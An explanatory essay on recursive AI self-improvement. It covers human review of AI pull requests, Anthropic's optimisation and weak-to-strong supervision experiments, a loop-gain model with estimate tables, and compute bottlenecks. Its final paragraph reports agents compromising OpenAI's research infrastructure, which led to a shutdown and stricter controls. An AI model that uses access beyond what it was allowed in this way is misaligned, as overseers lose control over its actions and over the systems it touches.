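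Public code allows a partial check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open AI repositories from 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of recent pull requests. That is far below Anthropic's 80%, but it counts only AI use that leaves a trace, and the most valuable code at leading companies is private. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for those with traces was typically 8 points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave weight to individual contributors. Among contributors the paper classed as "fleet operators", the rate was below 30%, down from about 50% in early 2024. The fall in human review that Hao He's team saw at one software company therefore also appears in parts of AI development, though mainly among the contributors who automate most.

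### Research with and without a score

Writing code faster is useful to a laboratory mainly if it leads to better experiments and ideas. AI does best on tasks where a program can score each attempt. Anthropic gives each model it releases one such task, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI system without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

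This is strong evidence of progress on one kind of task. It doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast, because the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Code that engineers have already tuned for years has much less room for improvement.

Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open research problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed and ran all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

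Agents did far worse without such a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a method called shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' authors rejected both results.

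Two papers are a small sample, and authors may prefer answers that resemble their own. Still, Ashby's search problem offers a plausible explanation for the contrast with Anthropic's experiment. An agent with a numerical score can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that help, but on an open question it must first work out what would count as a good answer.

Anthropic tested this kind of judgment more directly. It selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the person's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the person's choice was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The higher score of Mythos Preview,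 the newer model, suggests that models' research judgment is improving, but people would still have to know when to take their advice.

### When faster research feeds on itself

For AI research, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the loop gain as the product of three responses. AI progress can accelerate without more researchers or chips if

r × e × c > 1.

Here c is the percentage rise in a model's capability from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency, which goes up when training a model to the same capability takes less computing power. The second factor, e, is the percentage rise in effective research effort from a 1% rise in capability. The third, r, is the return to research, which is the long-run percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency from a 1% rise in research effort.

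If efficiency and effort both grow steadily, r is simply the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Published estimates of yearly growth in efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. Research effort includes both people and computing power. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Combining these estimates gives a wide range for r:

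| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if it grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 1.9 |

For example, log 3/log 2 is about 1.6. If each 1% gain in efficiency also produced 1% more research effort, r alone would determine whether the loop sustains itself, and the published figures are consistent with either outcome. Those figures also exclude the computing power that companies use to run their research agents, for which Cunningham's team found no data.

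Computing power for experiments may limit e. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went into the final training of models, and most of the rest went into experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week. If AI lets its researchers prepare 1,000, they can still run only 100. They gain something by choosing the best 100, but that takes judgment that agents still lack. If AI also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, they can run more. One attempt to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power was inconclusive.

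An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are scarce there. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its model GPT-6 Astra for security reasons. In the next week, the computing power used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the fall. OpenAI also reports that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since its records began in January 2025. But the company had far more computing power by then, so agents weren't the only reason for the increase.

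### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch AI's capabilities index to make a rough estimate of the whole loop. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research and development at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. On this estimate the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but the gain per point seems to have been rising.

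At 9% a point, a typical year's rise of 14 points would make research about 3.3 times as productive (1.09¹⁴), which is close to what Anthropic's employees reported. Since such reports can be far too high, it is worth trying other values. If the responses stay constant, the loop gain is the logarithm of the gain per point divided by the logarithm of 1.15:

| Rise in research productivity from 14 points | Per point | Loop gain | Long-run pace, compared with no feedback |
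|---|---|---|---|
| 1.46-fold | 2.7% | 0.19 | 1.2 times |
| 2-fold | 5.1% | 0.35 | 1.5 times |
| 3.3-fold | 9% | 0.62 | 2.6 times |
| 7.1-fold | 15% | 1 | no fixed limit |

The first row uses the gain in pull requests from Hao He's study, which measured ordinary software work, not AI research. The last column is calculated with the formula 1/(1 − g) and assumes that staff and computing power keep growing at their usual rates. It shows that a loop too weak to sustain itself could still more than double the pace of algorithmic progress. But the whole table depends on the 15% threshold, which is based on the same uncertain estimates as r.

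The responses may also fall as AI takes over the easier parts of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI helps to improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%, and reducing its use to zero cuts the total by half. After that, progress stalls unless AI improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven help to cause temporary spurts. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms but not at most other economically valuable tasks.

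### Whether the loop has already begun

AI now speeds up its own development in the broad sense that models do useful work on their successors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that his essay called for regulation and a slower pace. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist also called that month for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. People who see the unpublished evidence are evidently worried about the pace, but their public statements don't include an estimate of the loop gain.

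In its June report, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well. Its reason is that people could concentrate on the few per cent of the work that sets direction. The bottleneck formula supports a large but limited speed-up in that case. If people had to do 5% of the original work at their old speed, research could become at most 20 times as fast.

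The same report argues that model improvement is accelerating, because the length of software tasks that models can complete now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. It gives three examples. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take a person about 4 minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete 90-minute tasks, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. Task length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Coding agents became common in the second year, so these examples give no sign that agents sped up progress, though three models are also too few to show a slowdown.

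Epoch AI's index has also risen at a fairly steady pace since 2024, even though coding agents spread and spending on computing power grew enormously. If AI research had become several times as productive, one might expect the index to have risen noticeably faster. AI's help may only have offset the growing difficulty of further progress, as larger research teams did in chip development. The gains may also take time to appear, because developers have to turn research into a finished training run.

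AI agents can also slow research down. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This was negative feedback, since more capable agents led to stricter controls, which reduced training.
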